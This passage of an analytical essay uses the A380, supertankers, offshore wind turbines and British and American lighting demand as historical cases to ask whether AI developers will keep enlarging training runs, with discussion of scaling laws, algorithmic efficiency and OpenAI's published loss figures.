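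City growth also favoured twin-engine jets. Mid-sized cities were growing almost twice as fast as megacities, according to the World Economic Forum (2019), and Airbus's twin-engine A350 had outsold the A380 three to one. In February 2019, Airbus (2019) announced that Emirates, by far the largest customer, had cut its total order from 162 A380s to 123 and would buy 70 smaller Airbus jets. No other airline had enough A380s on order to keep the factory open. Airbus had delivered 234 by then and finished with 251, so Emirates took nearly half of them. It could use that many because it connects passengers from all over the world through a single hub in Dubai. Boeing delivered its last 747 in January 2023.

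The A380 isn't a clean test of the effect of size, because its technology was also older than its rivals'. *Airbus to end production of its flagship A380 airliner* (Engineering News) reports that composite materials made up nearly 25% of its structural weight, compared with about half for the Boeing 787 and the A350, and that it needed four engines to their two. Katz and Kammel (2019), in *Airbus Ends Production of A380 Superjumbo After Emirates Rethinks Order*, likewise report that airlines preferred aircraft both smaller and more fuel-efficient. A new superjumbo with modern engines might have done better, but few airlines would have bought one, so its maker would have had to recover the development cost from a small number of sales. Manufacturers had more reason to put their best technology into mid-sized aircraft, which kept getting cheaper to run after the flagship had stopped growing.

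### Supertankers

Bigger oil tankers, like bigger boilers, cost less per unit of capacity, because the space inside a hull grows faster than the amount of steel needed to build it. Deadweight, the usual measure of a tanker's size, is the total weight it can carry, nearly all of it cargo.

| Ship | Date | Deadweight (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| *Idemitsu Maru* | 1966 | just over 200,000 |
| *Globtik Tokyo* | 1973 | about 484,000 |
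| *Batillus* | 1976 | about 554,000 |
| *Seawise Giant* | 1979, lengthened by 1981 | about 565,000 |
| TI class (four ships) | 2002–03 | about 442,000 |

A war closed the Suez Canal from 1967 to 1975, which encouraged the growth in tanker size. Tankers from the Persian Gulf to Europe had to sail around Africa, so owners no longer gained anything by keeping them small enough for the canal. The longer voyage also increased the advantage of large ships, because they spent a smaller share of their time in port.

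Large tankers still had to fit through shallow sea routes. Fully loaded, the *Seawise Giant* reached 24.6 m below the waterline, too deep for the English Channel. The Strait of Malacca, on the main route from the Gulf to East Asia, allows a draught of about 20.5 m. A rough estimate from the ship's dimensions suggests that it would have had to leave a fifth of its cargo behind to get through. Under the six-tenths rule, the ship cost 22% less per tonne of capacity than a 300,000-tonne ship. With a fifth of its capacity empty, its cost per tonne carried would be only about 3% lower than that of a full 300,000-tonne ship.

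The *Seawise Giant*'s cargo was also awkwardly large for buyers. A refinery processing 200,000 barrels a day would take 20 days to use the ship's four million barrels, so the buyer needed enough tanks to store the oil and enough money to pay for it all at once. An accident could also be disastrous. In 1978, the *Amoco Cadiz*, less than half as big, spilled about 220,000 tonnes of crude off Brittany.

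Seaborne crude shipments then fell by about 40% between 1979 and 1985, because high prices cut consumption and new fields in the North Sea and elsewhere opened closer to customers. The *Batillus* was scrapped in 1985, after less than ten years in service.

The fall in trade explains why owners stopped ordering bigger ships, but not why they never started again. Shipments had passed their 1979 level by about 2000, but the four TI-class ships that followed were still a fifth smaller than the *Seawise Giant*, and they have been used for much of their lives as floating storage. The standard long-distance tanker carries about 300,000 tonnes, or two million barrels, and ports, storage tanks and contracts all suit that size. A much bigger ship would have to save enough to pay for changes to all of them, which seems the most likely reason nobody has built one.

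### The physics and cost of a bigger wind turbine

The power that a wind turbine produces is

power = ½ × ρ × πr² × v³ × C

where ρ is the density of the air, r is the blade length, v is the wind speed, and C is the share of the wind's energy that the rotor captures. Doubling the blade length quadruples the area that the blades sweep, and so the power. If every part grows in proportion, however, the mass grows with the cube of the length and rises eightfold. Each megawatt then needs twice as much material.

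The 15 MW turbine made by Denmark's Vestas has a rotor 236 m across. The world's largest turbine, a 26 MW machine from China's Dongfang Electric, has a 310 m rotor. Its swept area and power are both 1.73 times those of the Vestas machine, as expected if power grows with the square of rotor diameter. If weight grew with the cube of the diameter, the Dongfang machine would weigh 2.27 times as much, or 31% more per megawatt. Designers have so far kept weight from growing that fast. Musial, the chief engineer for offshore wind at America's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), credits lighter materials and better control of loads, and sees no hard physical limit to further growth.

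Turbines are only part of the cost of an offshore wind farm, because each one also needs a foundation, a cable and a visit from an installation ship. A 1,000 MW farm needs 500 turbines of 2 MW, 67 of 15 MW or 39 of 26 MW. Going from 2 to 15 MW eliminates 433 foundations, while going from 15 to 26 MW eliminates only 28 more.

A simple model gives the best size. Let the cost of the turbine per megawatt rise with the square root of its power P, as the cube law implies, and let each position in the farm cost a fixed amount:

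cost per MW = a√P + b ÷ P

Here a and b are constants. The total is lowest when the first term is twice the second, so turbines should make up two thirds of the cost. An engineer quoted in Scientific American's *The World’s Largest Wind Turbine Will Smash Previous Records* says transport, construction and installation account for 70–80% of the cost of an offshore wind farm in China, so by that measure turbines there are still far too small.

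But the model uses the same cost per position for every turbine size, although a bigger turbine needs a heavier foundation and a bigger ship. An analyst quoted in Reuters Events' *Wind turbine makers halt race for size to focus on cost, delivery* says that higher vessel costs partly cancel the savings from larger turbines.

Onshore turbines in the United States reached this kind of limit early. Low bridges, some with only 4.3 m of clearance, and limited crane capacity kept the average turbine near 2 MW for about a decade. According to Musial, the stable size let suppliers organise mass production, and the cost of onshore wind power fell by 63% between 2009 and 2022. Costs could fall without ever-larger turbines, although the stable size does not explain the whole decline because turbines started growing again during that period.

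### Why Western makers stopped at about 15 MW

Coastal factories can load blades straight onto ships, so roads and bridges did not limit the size of offshore turbines. The largest models grew from about 8 to 15 MW in a decade. Developers competed for state-backed power contracts, and bigger turbines let them offer lower prices.

Vestas announced its 15 MW model in 2021. In January 2023, its chief executive, Henrik Andersen, said turbines were big enough for now and the company had no plans for larger ones, The Star's *Vestas CEO* reported. Vestas's American competitor GE Vernova announced a 17–18 MW model two months later but dropped it in 2024 in favour of a 15.5–16.5 MW design.

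GE Vernova's decision led New York State to cancel three planned wind farms off its coast, with a combined capacity of 4,000 MW. The developers had won provisional contracts with bids that assumed they would use the larger turbine, which had not yet been built. Storrow and Richards (2024), in *How the death of a mega-turbine rattled US offshore wind*, calculate that the cancellations removed almost half of the 9,000 MW of offshore wind that New York wanted by 2035.

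GE Vernova gave no reason, but others in the industry blamed short product lives. In *It's time to slow down on turbines*, Henseler and Dehoorne (2024), of Vestas and its supplier ZF Wind Power, explain that each new model requires new moulds, trucks, cranes and ships, and that some of the ships may not fit existing harbours. Suppose all this costs $1 billion and a maker sells 200 turbines a year. The maker has to recover $1.7 million per turbine if the model stays on sale for three years, but only $0.6 million if it stays on sale for eight.

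Western makers were already short of money after years of intense competition and volatile costs. Since 2020, they had announced only 29 new onshore and offshore turbine variants, compared with more than 426 from Chinese companies. A Wood Mackenzie analyst told Reuters Events that the main reason was pressure on profits.

Vestas had an interest in slowing the race to build larger turbines, since it had a 15 MW turbine to sell and nothing larger. But people with less to gain made similar complaints. The energy company Equinor, which buys turbines, acknowledged that their growth was "threatening profitability", according to E&E News' *Huge new wind turbines face backlash*. In the same article, Musial complains that developers ignored whether ports and ships could handle the machines. In a presentation, Musial cites an estimate that 15 MW turbines will require $36 billion of investment in American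 ports. Developers do not control that spending, and port owners may hesitate if the next model could make their investment obsolete.

Larger turbines also give factories less practice. NREL assumes that the cost of floating offshore wind falls by 11.5% each time production doubles. If factories learn from the number of machines they build, rather than from total capacity, then using 26 MW turbines instead of 15 MW ones means building 42% fewer machines for the same capacity, which leaves costs about 10% higher than they would otherwise be. Musial thinks that the savings from practice at 15 MW could exceed those from building larger turbines. This is reasonable, but the industry has not built enough 15 MW turbines to test it. Sustained cost reductions did not begin until 2015, ten years after the first 5 MW prototype went up.

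### A pause that rivals did not join

Chinese companies kept building larger turbines. Dongfang finished installing its 26 MW turbine at a test site in 2025, and Xinhua's *China's cumulative offshore wind capacity exceeds half of global total* (2026) reports that a Chinese turbine of that size now supplies the grid. In January 2026, China installed the first 20 MW turbine at sea, about 30 km off Fujian (The Maritime Executive, *China Installs First 20 MW Offshore Wind Turbine*, 2026). Chu (2026), in *China's new offshore wind power project using ultra-large wind turbines*, reports that a wind farm off Guangdong with 33 turbines of 18 MW reached full operation in September. Companies may build prototypes partly for show, so this wind farm is better evidence that customers want bigger machines.

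Orders for the largest turbines may follow. Seetao's *The world's first batch project of 26MW offshore wind turbines has landed* (2026) describes a plan to install three 26 MW turbines and twelve 20 MW turbines at a project in Fujian. Ming Yang has announced a 50 MW floating machine, but it would carry two 25 MW rotors on one platform, and neither rotor would set a record.

Conditions in China are more favorable to larger turbines. In 2024, it had 20 turbine-installation ships under construction, while the United States had one. Caroline Lytton of Oxford University's Smith School says that turbines are growing too fast for shipbuilders to keep up, but that China has the money and a government willing to clear the space (quoted in Vetter, *Fortune*, 2025). China also has more than half of the world's offshore wind capacity, so its ports and factories can expect steady orders. When the government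 ended subsidies for offshore wind in 2022, developers had to find savings elsewhere.

The Chinese turbine maker CSSC Science & Technology also rejects the idea that bigger is always better, according to a company-sponsored article, 每经网's *以“深海品质”回应风电新周期，中船科技重磅新品亮相CWP2026* (2026). In October 2026, the company introduced a 14 MW offshore turbine based on its 18 MW design. The new model has a 285 m rotor, much wider than that of Vestas's 15 MW machine, because customers at sites with weaker winds need long blades more than a powerful generator.

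The Western pause was only partial. Siemens Gamesa, the other large European maker, installed a 21.5 MW prototype in Denmark with help from a €30 million European Union grant, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *Offshore Wind Turbines in 2025*. GE Vernova has permission to test a turbine of up to 18 MW in Norway, though it has announced only a 15.5 MW prototype there.

The size of the turbines these companies sell has barely changed. Turbines ordered for European offshore projects averaged 14.6 MW in 2025, about the same as in the previous two years (WindEurope, *Wind energy in Europe*, 2026). In November 2026, Siemens Gamesa agreed to supply 69 turbines of 15 MW for a Dutch wind farm, with installation due in 2029 (Joule Post, *Siemens Gamesa to Supply 69 15 MW Turbines*, 2026). The turbines Europe connected in 2025 averaged only 10.7 MW, so the average size of newly connected turbines will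 keep rising for several years even if the largest model does not get bigger.

The pause therefore limited the size of Western turbines, but the world's largest turbine still grew by more than half in the meantime. The Western companies also needed no agreement to pause, since each had its own financial reasons to stop. Proposals to slow AI are harder to carry out, because developers would have to hold back even when a larger training run is in their own interest.

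So far, Western makers have been able to hold off building bigger turbines because they and Chinese makers mostly sell to different customers. In 2024, Chinese companies made about 60% of all offshore turbines, but 99% of those stayed in Asia. If Chinese makers win large orders in Europe, the pause may end. An analyst at Aegir Insights told Reuters Events that GE Vernova and Vestas may have to build bigger turbines if competitors do. Wood Mackenzie's analyst expected larger Western models from about 2029 or 2030 in any case. Government policy could keep the markets apart for longer. Offshore Engineer's *Vestas CEO Calls For EU Crackdown on Chinese Software* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Vestas's chief executive asked the European Union to consider banning, on security grounds, Chinese components that contain software.

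### What an AI training run has to fit

A training run also depends on its surroundings, but mostly while it is under way. Afterwards, the developer can copy the resulting model to any data centre with suitable chips.

| Flagship | What it has to fit | What happens if it is too big for demand |
|---|---|---|
| A380 | gates, taxiways, runways | it flies with empty seats |
| Supertanker | harbours, straits, storage tanks | it sails partly loaded |
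| Wind turbine | factories, ports, installation ships | its maker sells too few to recover the cost |
| Training run | data centres, electricity, networks | the developer can use the chips for other work |

The last row shows an important difference. An airline cannot split a half-empty A380 into two flights, but the owner of a data centre can divide it among several customers, as SpaceXAI already does with Colossus 2. Building a site that turns out too large for one training run is therefore less risky than building a superjumbo, provided other customers want the chips.

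Varied demand also affects AI differently. Wilson found that technologies with many kinds of customer were slower to adopt large units. AI customers vary too, and those who want quick, cheap answers may prefer a small model. A larger model needs more chips for each working copy and usually costs more per answer, so customers can limit the size of the models developers offer. They limit training compute less, because a developer can train a small model for longer, or use a large one to help train smaller ones and spread the cost of the large training run over all of them.

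Chip suppliers are the closest parallel to wind power. New generations of AI chips arrive quickly and often need more power and cooling in each rack, so a building designed for one generation may not suit the next. Data-centre owners could start to want longer product lives, as turbine suppliers did. But Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has been highly profitable, so it has much less reason than Vestas to slow its releases. Even if it did, developers could keep enlarging their training runs by using more of the same chips.

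## Household lighting: when people have enough

Airlines stopped ordering the A380 because they could not fill it, but demand for flying kept growing. Demand for a service can also level off while the service keeps getting cheaper. The price of lighting has fallen for two centuries, which makes it a good test of whether this happens. Lighting has no flagship that keeps getting bigger, so the case concerns only how much of a service people want.

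Lumens measure how much light a lamp gives off. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens and an old 60-watt incandescent bulb about 700. A lamp's efficiency is the number of lumens it gives per watt. Economists count light use in lumen-hours, so a candle that burns for an hour supplies about 13 lumen-hours.

### Three centuries of light in Britain

Nobody metered light, so Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, worked out British use from fuel records. They took candle prices from the accounts of institutions such as Eton College and the Navy, and later prices from gas companies and government statistics. For each fuel, they estimated the share used for lighting and multiplied that amount by the efficiency of lamps at the time. Many of the shares are partly guesswork. For example, lighting's share of electricity falls from 60% in 1900 to 14% in 2000, but only the later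 figure is based on survey data.

The table gives their results in pounds at 2000 prices. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours per person | Spending on light per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | £2,000 | 1,300 | £19 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
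| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

Between 1800 and 2000, the price of light fell more than 3,000-fold and total use rose about 40,000-fold, partly because the population grew. In 1800, the average person used as much light each day as a wax candle gives in 15 minutes. By 1900, daily use equalled the light from one 60-watt bulb lit for an hour, and by 2000 it equalled the light from two such bulbs left on day and night. These figures include lighting in streets, shops and offices, so people used less at home.

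In the nineteenth century, light became 32 times cheaper and people spent seven times as much on it. In the twentieth, it became 100 times cheaper and they spent half as much, although their incomes had risen fivefold. Use per person still rose 50-fold because the price fell much faster than spending. Fouquet and Pearson describe total use as fairly flat in the last quarter of the century, after which it began to grow again.

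The nineteenth-century boom in lighting came from new lamps and new customers. Gas lamps were twice as efficient as tallow candles, and Britain had 200 gas suppliers by 1829. Many poorer households could not afford gas pipes, but from the 1860s they could buy paraffin lamps. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that light became much more valuable once people had enough of it to work, study or meet friends after dark. As these activities became routine, people had less reason to buy more light.

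### What a more efficient lamp did to energy use

Incomes and prices changed together, so Fouquet and Pearson used a statistical model to separate their effects. They fitted it to data from 1715–65, then 1716–66, and so on up to 1958–2008. Their estimate for each year averages the results from every fifty-year period that includes it.

The income elasticity, the percentage change in light use for a 1% change in income, peaked at about 3.5 in the 1890s and was only 0.3 in the 2000s. The price elasticity peaked earlier, at 1.7 in the 1860s, and had fallen below 1 by the 1900s. With the formula for resource use, e^(ε−1), these values give the effect of doubling lamp efficiency while incomes stay the same:

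| Decade | Price elasticity | Light use | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 1.2 | 2.3 times as much | up 15% |
| 1860s | 1.7 | 3.2 times as much | up 62% |
| 1900s | 0.9 | 1.9 times as much | down 7% |
| 1940s | 0.4 | 1.3 times as much | down 34% |
| 2000s | 0.6 | 1.5 times as much | down 24% |

In the 1860s, better lamps greatly increased the fuel Britain burned for light. By the 2000s, the same improvement would have cut energy use by about a quarter, though people would still have used 50% more light. The price elasticity of demand for light rose from 0.4 in the 1940s to 0.8 in the 1990s before falling back. Income elasticity fell much more consistently. By the end of the twentieth century, people bought little extra light as their incomes rose, but they still used more when light became cheaper.

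The exact elasticities are uncertain and, as Fouquet and Pearson acknowledge, may be artefacts of the method. For periods around 1850 to 1870, the model gave income elasticities of roughly −2 to −10, which would mean that people bought far less light as they grew richer. Fouquet and Pearson had no satisfactory explanation and left these results out, even though this period comes just before the peak. The estimate for the 2000s relies mostly on data from the second half of the twentieth century, so it could easily miss a recent change.

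A simpler check supports the overall pattern. If both elasticities had been 1 throughout, light use per person would have risen a little under 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually rose more than 200-fold in the nineteenth century and only 50-fold in the twentieth.

### A constant share of income?

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World's Appetite for Light*, came to a different conclusion. They collected 17 estimates of light use, covering Britain since 1700 and many other countries in recent decades, and found that one equation fitted them all well:

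light use per person = 0.0072 × income per person ÷ price of light

Multiplying both sides by the price shows that people spend 0.72% of their income on light, whatever it costs. Allowing for scatter in the data, Tsao and colleagues give a range of 0.39% to 1.30%. A constant share means both elasticities are 1, so more efficient lamps save no energy. They found no evidence of saturation, even in the richest countries.

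The two studies disagree even though they share much of their data. Seven of the 17 estimates, including all those from before 1993, are British figures from earlier work by Fouquet and Pearson. Tsao and colleagues changed one of these substantially. Fouquet and Pearson had assumed that British lamps in 2000 gave 25 lumens per watt. Tsao and colleagues thought this was too close to the efficiency of incandescent bulbs, since Britain also used many fluorescent lamps, so they substituted the European average for 2005, 54 lumens per watt.

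The change is reasonable, and it more than doubles the estimate of British light use in 2000. Tsao and colleagues estimate 46 million lumen-hours per person, compared with 13 million in Fouquet and Pearson's 2012 paper, so other differences must account for the rest of the gap. If the higher figure is right, light use grew about ninefold between 1950 and 2000, rather than fourfold.

But the substitution cannot explain why one study has a constant share of income and the other a falling one, because more efficient lamps give more light at a lower price and leave the electricity bill unchanged. The figures that Tsao and colleagues use for Britain also give a falling share. Multiplying their price by their estimate of use, and dividing by income, gives 2.1% in 1900, 1.0% in 1950 and 0.3% in 2000.

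This sixfold fall is easy to miss because Tsao and colleagues fitted their line on logarithmic scales to 17 estimates of light use per person that vary by a factor of 230,000. Over that range, a factor of six is a small deviation. A single line also averages the elasticities of three centuries. If demand was elastic in the nineteenth century and inelastic in the twentieth, the average can be near 1 without describing either period. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that the share may decline slightly as countries get richer.

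Their equation works better for comparing countries at about the same time. In their data for 2000–2006, the share is about 0.7% in the United States, 0.6% in Europe and 0.9% in the former Soviet Union, but below 0.4% in China. For changes within one rich country, Fouquet and Pearson's falling elasticities are more convincing.

### How much more light could people use?

Tsao and colleagues also consider what might limit a person's light use, which they split into the brightness of the surroundings, the hours of lighting and the area lit for that person. The average American used 136 million lumen-hours in 2001, roughly enough to light 46 square metres at 500 lumens per square metre, a typical office level, for all 5,840 waking hours in a year.

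People can't use light for many more hours a day, because they need to sleep and most need darkness to do it, but brightness and lit area could still grow. An overcast day provides about 5,000 lumens per square metre, ten times the office level, and a sunny one about 30,000. New American family homes had 27 square metres per person in 1950 and 78 in 2000, and people could light far more of the outdoors. Tsao and colleagues think the limit could be at least ten times higher for brightness and 10 to 100 times higher for area.

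These are estimates of how much light people could use, rather than how much they want. An office is already bright enough for most tasks, and people often prefer dimmer rooms in the evening. Americans in 2001 did not light their homes as brightly as a cloudy day, but this is weak evidence that they had enough light, because ten times as much would have cost nearly 7% of their income at the prices of the time. How much light people use when lamps are much cheaper is a better test.

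### Less electricity, but not necessarily less light

Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) provided such lamps. They use about 90% less electricity than incandescent bulbs for the same light. Compact fluorescent lamps, which many homes adopted first, use about 80% less. By 2024, 90% of American households used at least some LEDs indoors and 37% used only LEDs, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026).

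Electricity use fell sharply. In a study for the US Department of Energy, Lee, Donnelly and Phillips (2024), in *2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization*, give these figures for American homes:

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps installed (billions) | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Average power per lamp (watts) | 46 | 38 | 22 |
| Electricity for lighting (terawatt-hours, TWh) | 175 | 149 | 76 |

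This decline is hard to reconcile with a constant share of income. If people always spent the same share on light, the electricity they used for it would depend almost entirely on their income and the price of electricity, however efficient their lamps were. Lighting electricity fell by 57% in American homes in ten years, and by 53% in homes and commercial buildings together, but incomes did not halve and the price of electricity did not double. Fouquet and Pearson quote a 2010 forecast, extrapolated from past behaviour, that the world could use ten times as much light and twice as much energy for it by 2030. American buildings have so far used less energy for light. Tsao and colleagues could reply that new uses for light take decades to develop, and a single decade is too short to rule that out.

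Americans may have used as much light as before, despite the drop in electricity use, if the average lamp became 2.3 times as efficient (175 ÷ 76). An improvement of about that size is plausible, because incandescent bulbs' share of household lighting electricity fell from 78% in 2010 to 28% in 2020. The number of lamps rose by 12%, but so did the number of occupied homes, so the average home still had about 50 lamps. This suggests that people mostly put new bulbs in existing sockets. However, Lee and colleagues took the hours of use from a 2012 study, so their figures would not show whether people had started leaving lights on for longer.

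Britain had a similar decline. The Open University's *Energy in buildings*, citing government statistics, reports that homes used about 14 TWh for lighting in 2017, roughly a third less than in 2002. If the average lamp had become 1.5 times as efficient over that time, homes would have used the same amount of light. With lamps 2.8 times as efficient, they would have used more than 80% more light. Fouquet and Pearson's elasticity of 0.6 would produce the second outcome, ignoring changes in income and population. The UK government's *DUKES 2025 Chapter 5* (2025) also attributes some of the long-run fall in total household electricity use to more efficient lighting and appliances.

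Estimates of the electricity saved by better lamps can obscure this growth in light use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that the world's homes would use over 500 TWh more each year if lamps had not improved over the past decade. If this estimate assumes today's light use, it overstates the saving, because people would probably have used less light if it had stayed more expensive.

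### Brighter bulbs in German homes

Surveys of individual households can show whether people use more light after they switch bulbs. *A Brighter Future?* (Schleich, Mills and Dütschke, 2014) uses a 2012 survey of more than 6,000 German households about the last bulb they had replaced. Households reported the type and wattage of the old and new bulbs, and whether they left the new one on for longer. The researchers converted the types and wattages into lumens.

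In 923 cases, the household had switched to a more efficient type of bulb, on average 4.4 times as efficient as the old one. Compared with households that had not made such a switch, these households chose bulbs 23% brighter and used them about 6.5 minutes longer each day. Schleich and colleagues put the total rebound at 6.3%. For the main bulb in a living or dining room, they report 2.6% in their results but 4.4% in their conclusion. After about a third of the switches, people used less light, mostly because they had bought a dimmer bulb.

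The 6.3% is not directly comparable with Fouquet and Pearson's elasticity of 0.6. Schleich and colleagues divided the percentage increase in light by the percentage increase in efficiency, which was over 300%. With the constant-elasticity formula, a bulb that is 23% brighter and 4.4 times as efficient gives

ε = ln 1.23 ÷ ln 4.4 = 0.14

The longer hours would raise this a little, but it would stay far below 0.6. A household with the brighter bulb still saves 72% of the electricity, nearly all of the expected 77%.

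Some evidence suggests a larger response to LEDs. Mills and Schleich found that replacement bulbs were 23% brighter when people chose compact fluorescents and 47% brighter when they chose LEDs. Few bright LEDs were on sale in 2012, so the early switches may be a poor guide to later ones. The answers also depended on people's memory of an old bulb's wattage and their estimate of how long they left it on.

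The survey's design explains part of the gap between 0.14 and 0.6. Schleich and colleagues compared an old bulb with its replacement and excluded bulbs bought as part of a new light fitting, so they measured whether people wanted more light from lamps they already had. Fouquet and Pearson's figure covers the whole country over decades, including lamps in places that had none before. Schleich and colleagues expect cheaper light to encourage new applications more than greater use of existing lamps.

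### New uses and new users

Outdoor lighting is one such application, because people can keep adding lamps to gardens, paths and car parks after their rooms are bright enough. In 2024, 57.5 million of the 132.5 million American homes left at least one outdoor bulb on all night, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Lighting in U.S. homes, by housing unit type, 2024* (2026). Most of these homes used LEDs. A 60-watt incandescent bulb lit for ten hours a night uses 219 kilowatt-hours a year, more than a third of what the average American home used for all its lighting in 2020. An LED of the same brightness uses about 22. A household could replace one such incandescent bulb with five LEDs, get five times as much light and halve its electricity use for that lighting. One year's survey cannot show whether outdoor lighting is increasing, or whether people leave it on because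 light is cheaper.

Many people also had far too little light for demand to level off. In 1999, about two billion people had no grid electricity and relied largely on kerosene lamps. Tsao and colleagues estimate that these people used about 43,000 lumen-hours of light per person a year, a sixth of the British level in 1900. Each lumen-hour cost them almost 300 times as much as it cost Americans. Fouquet and Pearson cite a study of poor households in rural India in the 1990s, where the rebound cancelled 50% to 200% of the expected energy savings. Above 100%, more efficient lamps increased energy use, as they had in Victorian Britain.

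Demand for light therefore seems to reach a limit, but only for particular uses and people. A living room can be bright enough, and cheaper light will not lengthen the hours its owner is awake. Demand can grow again when people who had little light can afford more, or when someone finds a reason to light a place that was dark. Falling prices help with both, but they do not determine when a new use will appear. British demand responded most to price when gas and paraffin lamps were making evening activities possible for large numbers of people. A forecast based on the candle users of 1800 would have missed most of that growth, and one based on the households of the 1860s would have greatly overestimated what came later.

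## Whether AI developers could stop wanting larger training runs

During the twentieth century, British people used 50 times as much light but spent less on it. Similarly, people could use more AI every year while developers lose interest in ever-larger training runs.

Demand for AI is growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. But customers pay for a model's work, and a developer can serve more of them by running more copies of the same model. It needs a larger training run only if the run would improve the model enough to justify the cost, and if there is no cheaper way to get the same improvement.

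### What ten times the compute buys

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score the model. At each point in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, then average these values. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, which would fall to 0.69 if the probability were 50%.

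Researchers have found that loss falls as a power of training compute, C, a relationship known as a scaling law:

loss = E + k × C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is never fully predictable. The constants k and α come from fitting the formula to smaller runs. The fit in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study implies an α of about 0.15 for a developer that balances model size and data well. At that value, ten times the compute leaves 71% of the avoidable loss, the part above E (10^(−0.15) ≈ 0.71). The table starts from an arbitrary avoidable loss of 0.4.

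| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable loss | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.400 | – |
| 10²⁵ | 0.283 | 0.117 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.200 | 0.083 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.142 | 0.059 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.100 | 0.041 |

Each step takes ten times as much extra compute as the one before, but the reduction in loss is 29% smaller, so a given improvement takes 14 times as much compute. On its own, this looks like a good reason to stop making training runs larger.

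However, customers pay for what a model can do, not for lower loss. Suppose an AI agent carries out a long task in many steps, and a single bad mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step falls by 29%, the agent can complete tasks that are 41% longer with the same success rate. Each further tenfold increase in compute would add another 41%, even though the reductions in loss keep shrinking. Mistakes may not fall in proportion to avoidable loss, so this is only one way a small reduction could be valuable.

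The cost is also modest compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Grok 4's training run cost about $500 million, so one ten times as large would cost $5 billion at the same prices. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. If half of any extra revenue went on serving customers, a 14% increase in revenue would cover the additional $4.5 billion in a year. A company growing as fast as Anthropic could easily expect that much from a better model. But the larger run would also have to be a better use of $4.5 billion of computing than the company's other options.

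### Better methods can shrink a run or enlarge it

One alternative to larger training runs is to look for better training methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* measures each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2× means a model can reach the same loss with half the compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that frontier companies regularly find such gains, often about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×.

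Estimates of the combined effect vary widely. Epoch AI usually puts it at 3× a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates 4.5× a year for abilities overall and somewhat less than 3× for loss alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of 10× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that changing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold. Much of the progress may also come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms.

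If methods become three times as efficient, a developer can train an equally good model with a third of the compute or a better one with the same amount. The choice depends on what extra ability is worth. Let A be the efficiency of the methods, so that A × C is effective compute, and suppose that the developer picks the run size that maximises the model's value minus the cost of computing. When A triples and the price of computing stays the same, the best run size changes as follows:

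| How the model's value depends on effective compute | Best run size after A triples |
|---|---|
| One fixed level of ability is enough | one third as large |
| Value rises in proportion to the fall in loss (α = 0.15) | 13% smaller |
| Every tenfold increase adds the same value | unchanged |
| Value rises with the square root of effective compute | three times as large |

Even a developer whose revenue depended directly on lower loss would barely shrink its training runs. If the price of computing halved, it would make them 1.8 times as large. Diminishing returns therefore do not stop the flagship from growing while chips get cheaper. Growth would stop only if customers found an existing model good enough and saw little use in a better one, as in the table's first row.

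The table assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, but according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many methods help more in large runs. In Davidson's invented example, "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, gives a gain of 1.1× in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but 4× in one of 10²⁵. A developer with such a method has another reason to train at a larger scale.

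Methods that help more as compute grows may have produced most of the past gains. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the improvements it tested helped about equally at all scales, but together accounted for less than 10% of the total gain. Most of the total came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and this gain grew with compute. If a developer stopped enlarging its training runs, its methods might therefore improve more slowly too.

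Davidson expects this effect to be small. Companies probably compare their new methods with fairly recent ones, and training runs don't grow enough in between to inflate the measured gain much. In a hypothetical example, a year's work on methods is worth about 3.3× at the new run size and 2.5× at the old one. On those figures, a company that kept its runs the same size would still improve quickly.

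### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, but on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist did so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper gives the losses of OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

METR fitted two straight lines to these figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

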